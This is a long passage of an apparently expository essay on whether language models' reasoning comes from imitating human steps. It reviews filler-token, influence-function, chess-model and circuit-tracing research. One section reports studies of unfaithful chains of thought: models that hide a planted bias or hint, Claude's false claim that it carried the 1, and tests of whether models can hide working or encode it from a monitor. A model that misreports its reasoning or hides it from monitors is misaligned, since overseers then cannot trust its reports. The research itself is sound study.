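Christiano's own example was a forecast, and simple probability theory says what the comparison should give for an ideal model. Let x be the opening of the story about the bus drivers' vote, z an analysis the model might write, and y the outcome. If the model's probabilities all fit together, its direct forecast equals the average of its forecasts over the analyses it could write:

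q(y | x) = Σ q(z | x) q(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over every possible z. Suppose the model is equally likely to write an analysis that leads it to give refusal a probability of 0.9 and one that leads it to give 0.5. Its direct forecast is then 0.7. An experimenter who samples a single analysis gets 0.9 or 0.5, and does worse on average whatever the drivers decide. If they refuse, the average loss is 0.40 instead of 0.36, and if they accept, it is 1.50 instead of 1.20. The model made up the analysis from what it already had, so the analysis contains no news about the vote.

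When a real model does better at forecasting, sums or logic puzzles after writing out steps, its direct predictions must have been worse than what it could work out. Such a gain is a sign that the direct predictions still have avoidable loss, which is why Christiano expected the copied steps to lose their usefulness as models approach the limit.

The gain for real forecasts is harder to estimate. Judging how a vote will go resembles the commonsense questions that hardly improved in the tests by Sprague and colleagues. But one of the few non-mathematical tasks with a large published gain was getting a model to state how confident it is, and a forecast is a statement of confidence. A fair experiment would use events that happened after the model's training data ends and give both methods similar amounts of computation, for example by averaging direct forecasts from several differently worded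 prompts. Sprague and colleagues criticize chain-of-thought comparisons in general, including the ones they collected, for not matching computation in this way.

### How far models get without writing

Models have been getting better at answering directly, which is the "upstream" half of Christiano's comparison. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated models' time horizons for mathematics problems answered at once. A model's time horizon is the length of problem, in human working time, that it gets right half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and models' time horizons had been doubling every nine months. At that rate, they would reach around nine minutes by the end of 2026.

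The solving times are rough because Greenblatt had no human timings and asked Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each problem would take a typical entrant in the AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students. Even so, a person who needs three minutes for a problem usually works through several thoughts in order, while the model makes one pass through its layers before it starts to answer. The model could be using a compressed version of the human method or a different method, and its score would be the same either way.

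Writing out steps still helps models a great deal. In an April 2026 risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model's time horizon in mathematics was "much higher" with a chain of thought than without one, but withheld the supporting details.

Questions that chain facts together, like the one about Tesla, show more clearly where direct answers run out. Greenblatt built a set of them for *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), choosing combinations that a model was unlikely to have memorised. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of the questions with two links and 18% of those with three. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of the two-link questions. With four links, every model was at or near chance. (Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt started its answer for it and marked any response that returned reasoning as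 wrong. He allows a small chance that some hidden reasoning slipped through.)

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao suggested that models would keep struggling with such combinations. His test question, to be settled by 2026, was the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both gave the right answer, 168, in all 128 attempts.

Greenblatt also put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt, so that Opus 4.5 only had to match entries from one table to the next. When he repeated the problem and the tables, the model followed two and three links perfectly and four links more than 75% of the time. So it has enough layers to follow a chain of that length. The difficulty seems to be recalling a fact from its parameters early enough to use it in recalling the next.

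*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes an experiment by Biran and colleagues that supports this. Biran's group tested networks on questions such as "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'" and found that the networks identify the singer in early layers and look up the mother in later ones. When Biran's group copied internal values from a late layer back into an earlier one, the model correctly answered up to 66% of the questions it had previously got wrong. The copying gave the network a second chance to use its own intermediate result, as a written step does, but without words.

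Smaller models trained only to predict text can barely combine facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compared models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. All of them could complete a sentence with a named person's year of birth with at least 99.1% accuracy. When the question went through an intermediate person, most models were close to random guessing. Only the largest reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

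For a model like that, writing down the intermediate name should turn one question it can hardly answer into two it can answer easily. Christiano's explanation is most plausible in this case. The share of ability that depends on written steps changes with model size, since larger models do more of the chaining internally. Internal chaining and written steps can also multiply each other's effect. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model able to take two links within each written step could, in principle, reason twice as deep in a chain of thought of the same length.

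### Dots in place of steps

An ordinary chain of thought gives the model both words and extra forward passes. To separate the effects of the two, researchers replace the words with filler, such as a row of dots, before the model answers. The network still runs once for every dot, and later positions can use what it computed there.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with dots in commercial models and found no benefit over a direct answer. Models of that generation did gain from real steps, so the gain must have depended on the content of the steps and not only on the extra forward passes.

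*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a network can nevertheless learn to use dots. In the main task, the network receives a list of two-digit numbers, such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, and must decide whether any three of them add up to 00 when each column is added separately and only the last digit of each sum is kept. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. A small four-layer network reached 100% accuracy when it had dots before its answer. Without them it failed on the longer lists, even with five times as many training steps.

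The dots work because the problem splits into parts that don't depend on each other. At one dot the network can add 01 and 10, at the next 01 and 73, and so on through all the pairs. A later layer checks whether adding another number from the list brings any of these sums to 00.

Adding more dots does not let a network carry out a longer chain of calculations in which each step depends on the last. The token after a dot is another dot whatever the network has worked out, so no result goes back to the first layer. Information can move from one dot to the next only by moving up a layer, and the number of layers is fixed. Pfau and colleagues describe this limit using TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input is. A standard network stays within this class even with many filler tokens, while a long enough chain of thought can take it outside. Working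 out the combined effect of a long series of shuffles is one of the problems believed to lie outside TC⁰.

Filler tokens let a model do more calculations in parallel. To do more calculations in sequence, the model has to write tokens that carry its results forward. So even if written steps help only by adding computation, their content matters, though it doesn't have to be what a person would write.

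Learning to use dots was also difficult. Pfau and colleagues mixed examples containing dots with worked examples, and the network learned to use the dots only when the worked examples listed every sum in a fixed order. It did not learn to when they took shortcuts suited to each problem, as people's written steps do. This result might have suggested that models trained on human text would never learn to use dots.

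Some larger models answer more accurately when given filler text, without any special training. In Greenblatt's tests, a filler that counted from 1 to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-link questions and from 18% to 34% on three-link ones. Brauer and colleagues found similar effects in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models whose internal values researchers can inspect. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. When the task was to add two recalled facts, DeepSeek's accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. Another very large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on one task and not at all on addition.

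The filler is unlikely to have helped simply by prompting the models to continue a more careful kind of text. Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet all helped about equally, though scrambled sequences helped less. And filler placed before the question gave no gain, even though the input contained the same odd text. The models compute each position only from the text up to that point, so they cannot use the filler to start on a question that comes later.

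Brauer and colleagues then examined what the network was doing during the dots with the logit lens, which converts the values in a middle layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. For a question that adds two facts, the first number tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When they copied the stored values at the dots from one system of equations into a run on another, the model's answer changed 35% of the time, so the dots were part of the calculation.

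The most relevant comparison for the two views is between dots and written steps on the same equations. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as in a direct answer, but spread over more positions. With a written derivation, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it down. So on these equations, the model calculated each step as it came to it, much as Christiano's account requires, rather than solving the whole problem at the start and writing out the derivation afterwards.

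### Traces that belong to another problem

The imitation view implies that writing out steps helps because of what the steps mean, and Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has challenged this. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Some networks trained only on mazes and their solutions. Others trained on data that also included a trace before each solution. The trace is a log from A*, a standard search algorithm, and lists every cell the algorithm considers, with the distance travelled so far and an estimate of the distance remaining.

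The researchers trained another set of networks with shuffled logs, so that each maze came with the log of a search through a different maze, followed by the correct solution to the original maze. On new mazes of the same kind, the networks trained without logs solved 10.0%, those trained with the right logs solved 79.9%, and those trained with shuffled logs solved 83.3%. On cave-like mazes, a kind absent from training, the networks trained with the right logs solved none and those trained with shuffled logs solved 11.7%. The results were largely consistent with these when the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model of 8 billion parameters in the same three ways.

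Even the networks trained on correct logs did not always produce valid ones. Among their correct solutions to familiar mazes, 97.7% followed a valid log. The group takes the other 2.3% as evidence that valid steps and right answers are only loosely connected. That reading seems harsh, because the checker rejects a log for a single illegal move and logs can run to thousands of tokens. A separate test on longer problems gives stronger evidence. Networks trained on problems up to a certain length solved 67.8% of new problems in that range and 16.2% of the longest problems outside it, and only about half of their correct solutions to those longest problems came with a valid log. A* works on mazes of any size, so the networks had learned to produce something that looks like A* without fully learning the algorithm.

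The shuffled logs refute the claim that steps must be meaningful to be useful, but they are weaker evidence about models that learned from meaningful steps. A network trained on shuffled logs has seen half a million training examples that reward ignoring a log's content, so it can treat the log as filler. Pretraining on human writing instead rewards using the content of the steps, because worked solutions in textbooks usually lead to the answers printed below them.

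One of the group's own experiments supports this distinction. When they shuffled only a small share of the logs, accuracy fell, and it recovered as the share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. But one would also expect accuracy to fall if networks trained mostly on correct logs had come to rely on them and could not distinguish the correct logs from the shuffled ones.

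The correct logs raise a different problem for the imitation view, because they improved accuracy from 10% to 80% even though no one solves a maze by writing down two cost figures for every cell. The exhaustive lists of sums that taught small networks to use dots were not how people work either. A model can therefore gain a lot from writing out steps that people don't use, and the size of the gain doesn't show where the steps came from. For a language model, evidence of that has to come from its training text.

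### Steps that leave out the reason for an answer

A model's written steps often leave out what decided its answer, which suggests that the model may not rely on those steps. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues inserted a bias into the worked examples in a prompt, for instance by arranging them so that the right option was always A. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their chains of thought gave plausible arguments that never mentioned it. Arcuschin and colleagues later found similar rationalisation on ordinary comparison questions, with no planted bias.

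Models trained to reason at length also often fail to disclose what they used to reach an answer. In a 2025 study from Anthropic, Chen and colleagues put hints to the answer in the prompt and looked at cases where the model had used them. According to the summary by Brauer and colleagues, the share of these cases in which the models disclosed using the hint was often below 20%, though it was substantially higher in some settings.

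These experiments test influences that can affect a model's answer without any written steps. A hint that gives away the answer requires no calculation, so a model can use it in a single forward pass and write a chain of thought about something else. Similarly, Claude's answer did not depend on its false account of carrying the 1. But Emmons and colleagues argue that when a task is too hard to do without written steps, those steps have to contain the working. They found that models had difficulty hiding this working from a monitor without significant help.

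Anthropic takes much the same position on Claude Mythos Preview. The company has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning. It claims only that if information is missing from the written reasoning, the model is probably not benefiting from sequential reasoning about it. Anthropic found that filler helps the model a little, but only with calculations that can run almost entirely in parallel.

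A model could still use ordinary words as a private code, with the useful information in its choice of phrase or punctuation. Serial computation would work just as well that way. Anthropic tested this by replacing a model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and its performance did not fall. Paraphrasing would have destroyed a code that depended on exact wording, so at least on these problems, the information the model carried forward was in the ordinary meaning of its text.

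## Tracing abilities to the training text

If models copy human reasoning steps, people must have written those steps somewhere in the training text, and a model trained without them should lack the ability. Researchers could test this by deleting the relevant documents, retraining the model and checking what it can no longer do. Pretraining a new model for each deletion is expensive, so they mostly estimate the effect of a deletion mathematically or train small networks on text they design themselves.

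### Documents that influence an answer

An influence function estimates how much one training document contributed to one answer. Suppose a developer made a single document count very slightly more during training. The parameters would end up slightly different, and so would the probability of the answer. The document's influence is the rate at which the answer's log probability changes as the document's weight goes up:

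I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, f for the log probability of the answer, and L for the loss on document x. The gradient ∇L points in the direction that raises the loss on the document fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, which explains the minus sign. ∇f points in the direction that makes the answer more likely. The Hessian H describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves, and its inverse scales down changes in directions where that loss curves sharply. A document gets a high score if learning it moves the parameters in a similar direction to learning the answer. A score of 1 means that the document raises the log probability of the answer by 1, which makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

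In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Scoring all the pretraining text for even one question would take about as much computation as pretraining did, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents, each 512 tokens long. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. Each reasoning question required simple arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation for x, and the models wrote out their steps.

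The group could feasibly run the delete-and-retrain test only on the much smaller fine-tuning data. When they removed documents based on influence scores and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random. So the scores identify documents that affect accuracy, at least during fine-tuning.

The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure (one asked when the Beinecke Library opened). For reasoning questions, Ruis and colleagues found the answer in the top 500 only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. Yet for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search found lower-ranked documents in the sample that contained the results of individual steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3.

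The documents that ranked highly for the slope questions often explained how to find a slope. One was a JavaScript function containing the expression (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1), and another was a multiple-choice exam question about the same formula. Documents like these were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, although each question used different numbers. Most factual questions showed no such correlation, nor did most control questions, which looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning.

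These models' ability to find slopes seems to come from text in which people set out how to find them, as the imitation view predicts. The models were not looking up worked answers, though, and "copying" describes what they did only loosely. A JavaScript function states a procedure without carrying it out, but the models produced worked solutions in English with new numbers. That is closer to a student applying a formula than to reproducing a solution from memory.

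Code had a surprisingly large effect. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, were ten times as common among the most influential documents as in the pretraining text overall, and other code was about twice as common. Code was also overrepresented among documents that made the models' answers less likely, and Ruis and colleagues did not determine which kinds of code help and which hurt.

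The study's main weakness is that it searched only a sample of the training text, so it might have missed rare documents that the models relied on. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because subtracting small numbers is a common subject and the top documents were clearly relevant. Their account implies that models draw on a broad range of text when reasoning, so the top documents should make up a smaller share of the total influence on reasoning than on facts, but in the larger model they made up a bigger share. Ruis and colleagues suspect noise, because the top document for the question with the most extreme result was unrelated to that question.

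Influence scores cover everything the model writes, including stock phrases, and some of the correlation between questions came from how the models formatted their steps. The scores also do not show how a network computes 7 − 4 internally. Claude, for example, adds using two parallel paths, which presumably developed from text full of ordinary sums.

### When the text covers only part of a problem

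A model can have all the facts it needs to answer a question and still fail to connect them, because no training document mentions them together. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's pages on countries name their capitals, and its pages on cities describe their climates, but the page on France is unlikely to describe the climate of Paris. A model trained on these pages should answer better if it first writes that the capital is Paris.

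If A is the country, B the capital and C the climate, the model can chain together two relationships that it has often seen:

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) P(B | A)

The sum runs over every possible B, and the formula holds when A has no bearing on C except through B.

Prystawski and colleagues proved that such steps help in a simple case, a row of variables in which each depends only on the one before. The model is trained only on neighbouring pairs, and its training score includes an extra term that favours equal probabilities. For neighbours, the best model's probabilities fall between the true ones and equal ones. For two variables that never appear together, no data counters the extra term, so the model gives every value the same probability. Suppose the true probability of a "yes" is 0.9. Answering directly, the model gives it a probability of 0.5. If working through the intermediate variables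 preserves 80% of the true relationship, the probability becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

They then trained small language models from scratch on samples from artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which affected others. Each sample listed the values of a cluster of closely connected variables in random order, in lines such as "X42=1". Some strongly related pairs never appeared together in a sample, and the researchers asked the models to predict one member of such a pair from the other. The models were significantly more accurate if they generated values for intermediate variables first, even when they chose those variables themselves, but generating values for irrelevant variables did not help.

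The benefit of reasoning in steps depended on the training text. Steps made no substantial difference when the samples listed nearly all the variables at once. When the clusters contained variables that had little effect on each other, the models had no reliable steps to take and mostly predicted how common each value was overall. Direct answers were almost perfect for pairs that had appeared together in local clusters. To match the accuracy of a model trained on local clusters and using steps, a model answering directly needed over three times as much training, even with nearly complete samples that included the test pairs.

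This experiment supports one part of the imitation view and weakens another. Christiano says that a model's steps work for the same reasons they work for people, and Prystawski and colleagues suggest one such reason: people also experience the world in small pieces, near them in space and time, and have to connect the pieces by reasoning. But the models produced useful intermediate steps even though the samples from the artificial worlds were lists in random order, with no derivations to copy.

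The result also complicates Christiano's concession about the limit of training. Further training might never make these models' direct answers as good as their answers after written steps. The pairs that the researchers asked about never appear together in the training text, so errors about them don't increase the training loss. Written steps could therefore stay useful for questions that people's writing never covers, even in a model with a perfect training score.

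Abreu and colleagues found a similar benefit with facts spread across different authors. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the writing of simulated specialists, then asked it questions that required one fact from each of two specialists, so no simulated author could have answered them. Simple guessing from word associations got 20% right. The model got 34% right when it answered directly, even after training on 80,000 example questions that a single specialist could answer. Varying the wording of the facts raised this to 37%. When the model named the intermediate person or place first, it got over 60% right.

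### Chess players and committees

Chess is convenient for comparing a model with the people it learned from, because ratings measure the strength of both. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on games between players rated up to 1000, and at low temperature the networks played at about 1500. They learned only from the text of the games, one character at a time, without being given a board or the rules. A low temperature in effect takes a vote among the players, and whether that helps depends on the kind of mistakes they make.

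If a model gives move x the probability q(x), sampling at temperature τ uses

q_τ(x) = q(x)^(1/τ) / Σ q(y)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over every possible move y. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% spread themselves evenly over six bad ones. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 73% of the time, and near zero it always does. The mistakes were independent, so no single mistake attracts many votes.

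Now suppose that half the players make the same tempting mistake, 40% find the best move and 10% play something else. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the share of best moves to 38%, and near zero the model always makes the mistake. Averaging removes errors that differ between players, but it reinforces an error that many of them share.

In the experiment, the independent errors mattered more. At a temperature near zero, the network chose the move preferred by the chess program Stockfish in 29.6% of positions, compared with 22.6% at a temperature of 1. The lower temperature improved its chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, and Zhang and colleagues think these few positions account for most of the extra strength. They also suggest that the network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them because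 a 1500 player is not much like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes, whereas a 1000 player may be much like a 1500 player who does. Consistent with this, the moves in the 1500 data were less varied in common positions.

The Maia chess models show both effects. Their developers trained nine versions to predict the moves of players at rating levels from 1100 to 1900, each on 12 million games, according to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). Each version plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability (a temperature of zero). Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every version plays above the level of its training games. They compare the 1100 version to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose mistakes tend to cancel out.

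The 1100 version was rated between 1520 and 1576 on the chess website Lichess, depending on the speed of the game. The site's mean rating was 1525 when the research came out, so a model that had learned only from below-average players played at about the average level. These ratings are a rough guide, since they depend partly on who chooses to play against a bot.

Maia still makes mistakes that are common among the players it was trained on. Anderson and colleagues show a position where the versions of Maia for players rated below about 1500 predict a tempting but wrong pawn move. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can simply take it, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time.

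A model can sometimes avoid shared mistakes if the people who don't make them write more about the subject. Abreu and colleagues proved that, with two authors, this requires the author who is more likely to write about a question to also be, on average, more likely to answer it correctly. They then simulated authors who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. When there were enough authors and each wrote mostly about what they knew, a model trained on their text got nearly everything right.

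Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not. A model can outperform everyone who wrote its training text without using a better method than theirs, so superior performance alone is poor evidence for the predictor view.

A newer version, Maia-2, allows a more direct test of Yudkowsky's analogy of an actress who can play a man's mistakes without being as error-prone as he is. This single network takes a position and a rating and predicts the move a player with that rating would make. For *Playing Dumb* (2026), Jiao, Eilender and colleagues collected more than a million positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. They wanted to know whether the network has less information about the position when it imitates a weak player, or has the same information and uses it differently.

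They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read 172 chess concepts from the network's internal values, such as whether a piece is under threat. The probes were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. They then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns its internal values into moves. On positions it had not trained on, the network's share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The network therefore already had the information needed for the better move when it was predicting a beginner's blunder.

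So Maia-2 detects more in a position than the weak player it is imitating, which fits Yudkowsky's description well. But it also learned from stronger players, and Jiao and colleagues chose positions in which it already predicted the best move when imitating highly rated players. The experiment therefore shows that a model can detect more than the person it is imitating, but not that it detects more than everyone it learned from.

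A technique that improves play can also make predictions of human moves less accurate. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* reports that adding a search through possible continuations, the usual way to make chess programs strong, lowered the accuracy of Maia's predictions by 5 to 10 percentage points.

### Sequences that nobody reasoned out

Some training data contains no human reasoning steps. Biologists train similar networks on proteins, using amino acids as tokens, and forecasters train them on series of measurements such as temperatures or electricity demand. Evolution produced the proteins and physical or economic processes produced the measurements, so a network that predicts them well cannot have copied anyone's reasoning. Training a network to predict can therefore produce useful methods without human examples. A network trained on human writing does have such examples, though,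 and copying them might be easier to learn than a new method.

Models trained on both kinds of data are closer to ordinary language models. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes models that trained first on abstract sequences generated by simple algorithms, then on ordinary language, code or mathematics. The initial training improved the later training in all three areas. People designed the algorithms, but the sequences contained no explanations or examples of someone thinking through a problem.

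*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) considers the possibility that abstract data helps merely by giving the network's parameters a better overall size to start from, rather than by teaching the model methods. But it also found that particular kinds of data improved particular reasoning abilities, which a general change in parameter size would not easily explain. At least some of the machinery a model uses to reason can therefore come from data without human reasoning in it, even if the model later uses it to follow human steps.

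### Steps that the text leaves out

A record of experts' decisions may omit most of the thinking behind them. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess network trained only to predict moves, with no search. Its developers fine-tuned 14 copies, each on the games of one famous player, including ten of the current best players. World-class players have ratings of around 2,700 or more, but nearly all the copies stayed close to the original network's rating of about 1,900. Even before fine-tuning, the network predicted 54.1% of the moves by Hikaru Nakamura, one of those players, in games it had not trained on.

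The ratings come from different scales, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. The network had only a few thousand games from each player to learn from, which may be part of the reason. Another reason is that the game records include the moves Nakamura played but not the lines he considered and rejected. The network has to choose a move in a single forward pass, while he may have spent minutes calculating it. To match him, it would need another way to find the move, and it evidently had not learned one.

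Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks language models get most of their ability from imitation, argued more generally in 2026 that imitation cannot teach a network with fixed parameters to keep learning as people do. When someone studies a subject for months, her brain changes, and she comes to understand sentences that meant nothing to her at first. Her writing may show what she learned, but it does not contain those changes. A language model's parameters normally stop changing when training ends, so it would have to reproduce the effect of those brain changes using only the values it computes as it runs.

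Byrnes illustrates this with a program that learns to play the video game Breakout. It starts with random moves and improves over a million rounds of updates to its parameters. Suppose a second network learns to imitate this whole history, and its developers then freeze its parameters. Byrnes expects it to reproduce the kinds of play it saw, but not to keep improving for another ten million moves and discover strategies the program had never used. To do that, it would have to work out the result of millions of updates, each building on the last, and he sees no practical way to do so except by running them. He accepts that a network can imitate a few updates, so his argument allows for some learning within a prompt.

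For language models, Byrnes's test case is linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. He imagines training a model on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then putting linear algebra textbooks in the prompt and asking hard questions whose answers are not in them. He predicts that the model would fail, because a typical sentence in such a book relates one unfamiliar concept to another, and the model has only one forward pass to make sense of it before producing the next token. Its parameters don't change between passes, so the textbook is just as unfamiliar on the next one.

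Critics replied that the model could write notes, since a chain of thought allows many more serial steps than one pass. Once the model had worked out what a matrix does, it could explain it in terms it already understands, then use that explanation to tackle the next concept. Reinforcement learning could also teach it which explanations work best for it. Byrnes answered that notes only add more textbook material to learn from, and that a student who could send her notes back to herself before she had studied the subject would still need weeks to learn it.

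Another reply concerned the values that a model stores for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. One critic argued that, when predicting the next token, looking up these values is not very different from using changed parameters. By the end of a good explanation of matrices, the stored values might represent the new concept well enough for the model to build on it. Byrnes pointed out that each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so the values available to an early layer have gone through very little processing, however long the text is.

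Both sides are right about how the network works, but they disagree about how much of a new concept the model can pass on in words. When the model works out which element has Tesla's age at death as its atomic number, the number 86 is all it needs for the next step. The definition of an eigenvector (a vector that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning) helps only if the model can also make sense of "vector" and "matrix". In Greenblatt's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 could usually follow four links through tables in its prompt without writing anything. It might not be able to understand a sentence that depends on a much longer chain of new definitions unless it could first rewrite the sentence in familiar terms.

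That seems possible for much of mathematics, since mathematicians choose definitions so that others can use them without repeating the work behind them. Byrnes's example of the student is a weaker objection than it looks, because people also learn much faster from a good explanation than by discovering a subject themselves. But the critics have not shown that a model can do this with hundreds of connected concepts, each of which must be ready for use at once.

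Experiments on imitating a learner have not settled the question. One critic cited a study in which a network trained on another program's learning history improved faster than that program had. Byrnes noted that the history probably included later, better play, so the network could have copied good strategies without learning how to discover them. The critic agreed. A fairer test would train the network only on the period when the first program was still playing badly, then check whether the network improves beyond that level. Another critic trained a small network to imitate an algorithm that learns which of several gambles pays best. The network was trained on only 50 rounds at a time but kept learning up to round 100. This is a real example of imitated learning, though the task requires little more than keeping a count and an average for each gamble.

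In one forward pass, a standard network can carry out a number of learning updates at most roughly proportional to its number of layers, whether it learned by imitation or by reinforcement. Some critics therefore attribute this limit more to the network's design than to imitation. A design that passed information back from later layers to earlier ones might not have it. Developers could also periodically train a model on its own notes. Byrnes counts that as real learning because the parameters change, but he doubts that a closed group of models could keep inventing useful concepts this way.

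Byrnes said that nobody had carried out the linear algebra experiment. Researchers could approach it with a model trained only on text from before a chosen year. Arthur Cayley published his theory of matrices in 1858, so a model trained on earlier text would lack most of the subject, though it could still learn about determinants and systems of linear equations, which are older. The experimenter would have to give the model a modern textbook and ask questions that go beyond it. Asking the model to predict later events or rediscover a later theory would not test Byrnes's prediction, because his prediction concerns a model that has the textbooks in front of it.

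Even then, a failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1858 than modern developers use, and a model trained on so little might be unable to learn from any difficult textbook. A better comparison would use two models trained on equal amounts of modern text, with linear algebra removed from one model's training text. Both would get the same linear algebra textbook and questions. Both would also get a textbook on another subject missing from their training, to check that they were equally good at learning from a prompt.

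## What is found inside the networks

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out how it computes something like 7 − 4. A commenter on the post *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* suggested instead training people and networks on the same sequences and comparing their errors. The post's author doubted that any such comparison would be convincing unless someone also investigated the mechanisms behind the errors. Researchers have now investigated a few of these mechanisms, and they understand addition best.

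### How to read a network

Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and neurons, which then transform the values at a single position. Researchers can train a probe to read information from these values, such as the last digit of a sum or, in Maia-2, chess concepts. An accurate probe shows that the values contain the information, but the network may never use it.

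Researchers test whether a model uses the values inside it by changing them and checking its answers. In activation patching, they might run a model on "36 + 59 =" and save the values at one layer, then run it on "12 + 59 =" and insert the saved values. If the answer moves from 71 towards 95, the saved values carried the first number. In ablation, researchers instead set some neurons to zero or to their average value and see which answers go wrong.

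An attribution graph traces the chain of influences that leads to a model's output on one prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Single neurons usually respond to several unrelated things, so the group trained a "replacement model", described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, in which 30 million artificial features replace the neurons. Few features are active at once, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 9". The graph shows which features strengthened or weakened which others.

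The replacement model doesn't match Claude exactly, and it doesn't explain why the attention heads copy what they do. Each graph is therefore a hypothesis, which Lindsey and colleagues test by suppressing or boosting features in Claude itself. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are all successes.

Most of the other studies use small open models released between 2021 and 2025, and today's largest models may work differently. But many of these small models are base models, so their methods must come from pretraining.

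### The sum of 36 and 59

The graph for this sum shows two paths in Claude, one for the answer's rough size and one for its last digit. On the first path, a feature for adding something near 57 activates a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which in turn activates a feature for sums near 92. The numbers are approximate because these features respond to a range of values.

On the second path, a feature for numbers ending in 9 activates one for adding a number ending in 9. This activates a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which works like an entry in a memorised table. That feature then activates one for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

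Claude's method partly resembles what people do, since many people also know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15. But people using the school method get the tens digit by adding the tens and the carried 1, while Claude gets it from its estimate of the sum. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B has neurons for the ones digit and the tens digit of a sum, so Claude is not the only model with features of this kind.

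Claude also uses the table entry for 6 and 9 in text that contains no written sums. The entry was active in a set of astronomical measurements, where one measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the new one should end at about minute 45. It was also active in a list of references, just before Claude predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998.

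Whoever wrote that reference presumably copied the year from the article without doing any addition. Claude had to predict the year from the volume number, and it had learned in training to calculate it. This is a small, real example of what Yudkowsky described with his list of primes.

When asked how it had reached 95, Claude wrote that it had carried the 1. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer in that same conversation and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the school method of carrying.

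People also misdescribe how they calculate. In a 1998 study, Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave schoolchildren problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. Many children began to answer too quickly to have done both steps, but still said that they had added and then subtracted. Claude's false account therefore does not show that it thinks unlike a person. The evidence that Claude does not add the way schools teach comes from the graph and the interventions.

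### Dials and rules of thumb

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three base models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, on sums of two numbers below 100. They found that the models represent a number a approximately as

C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

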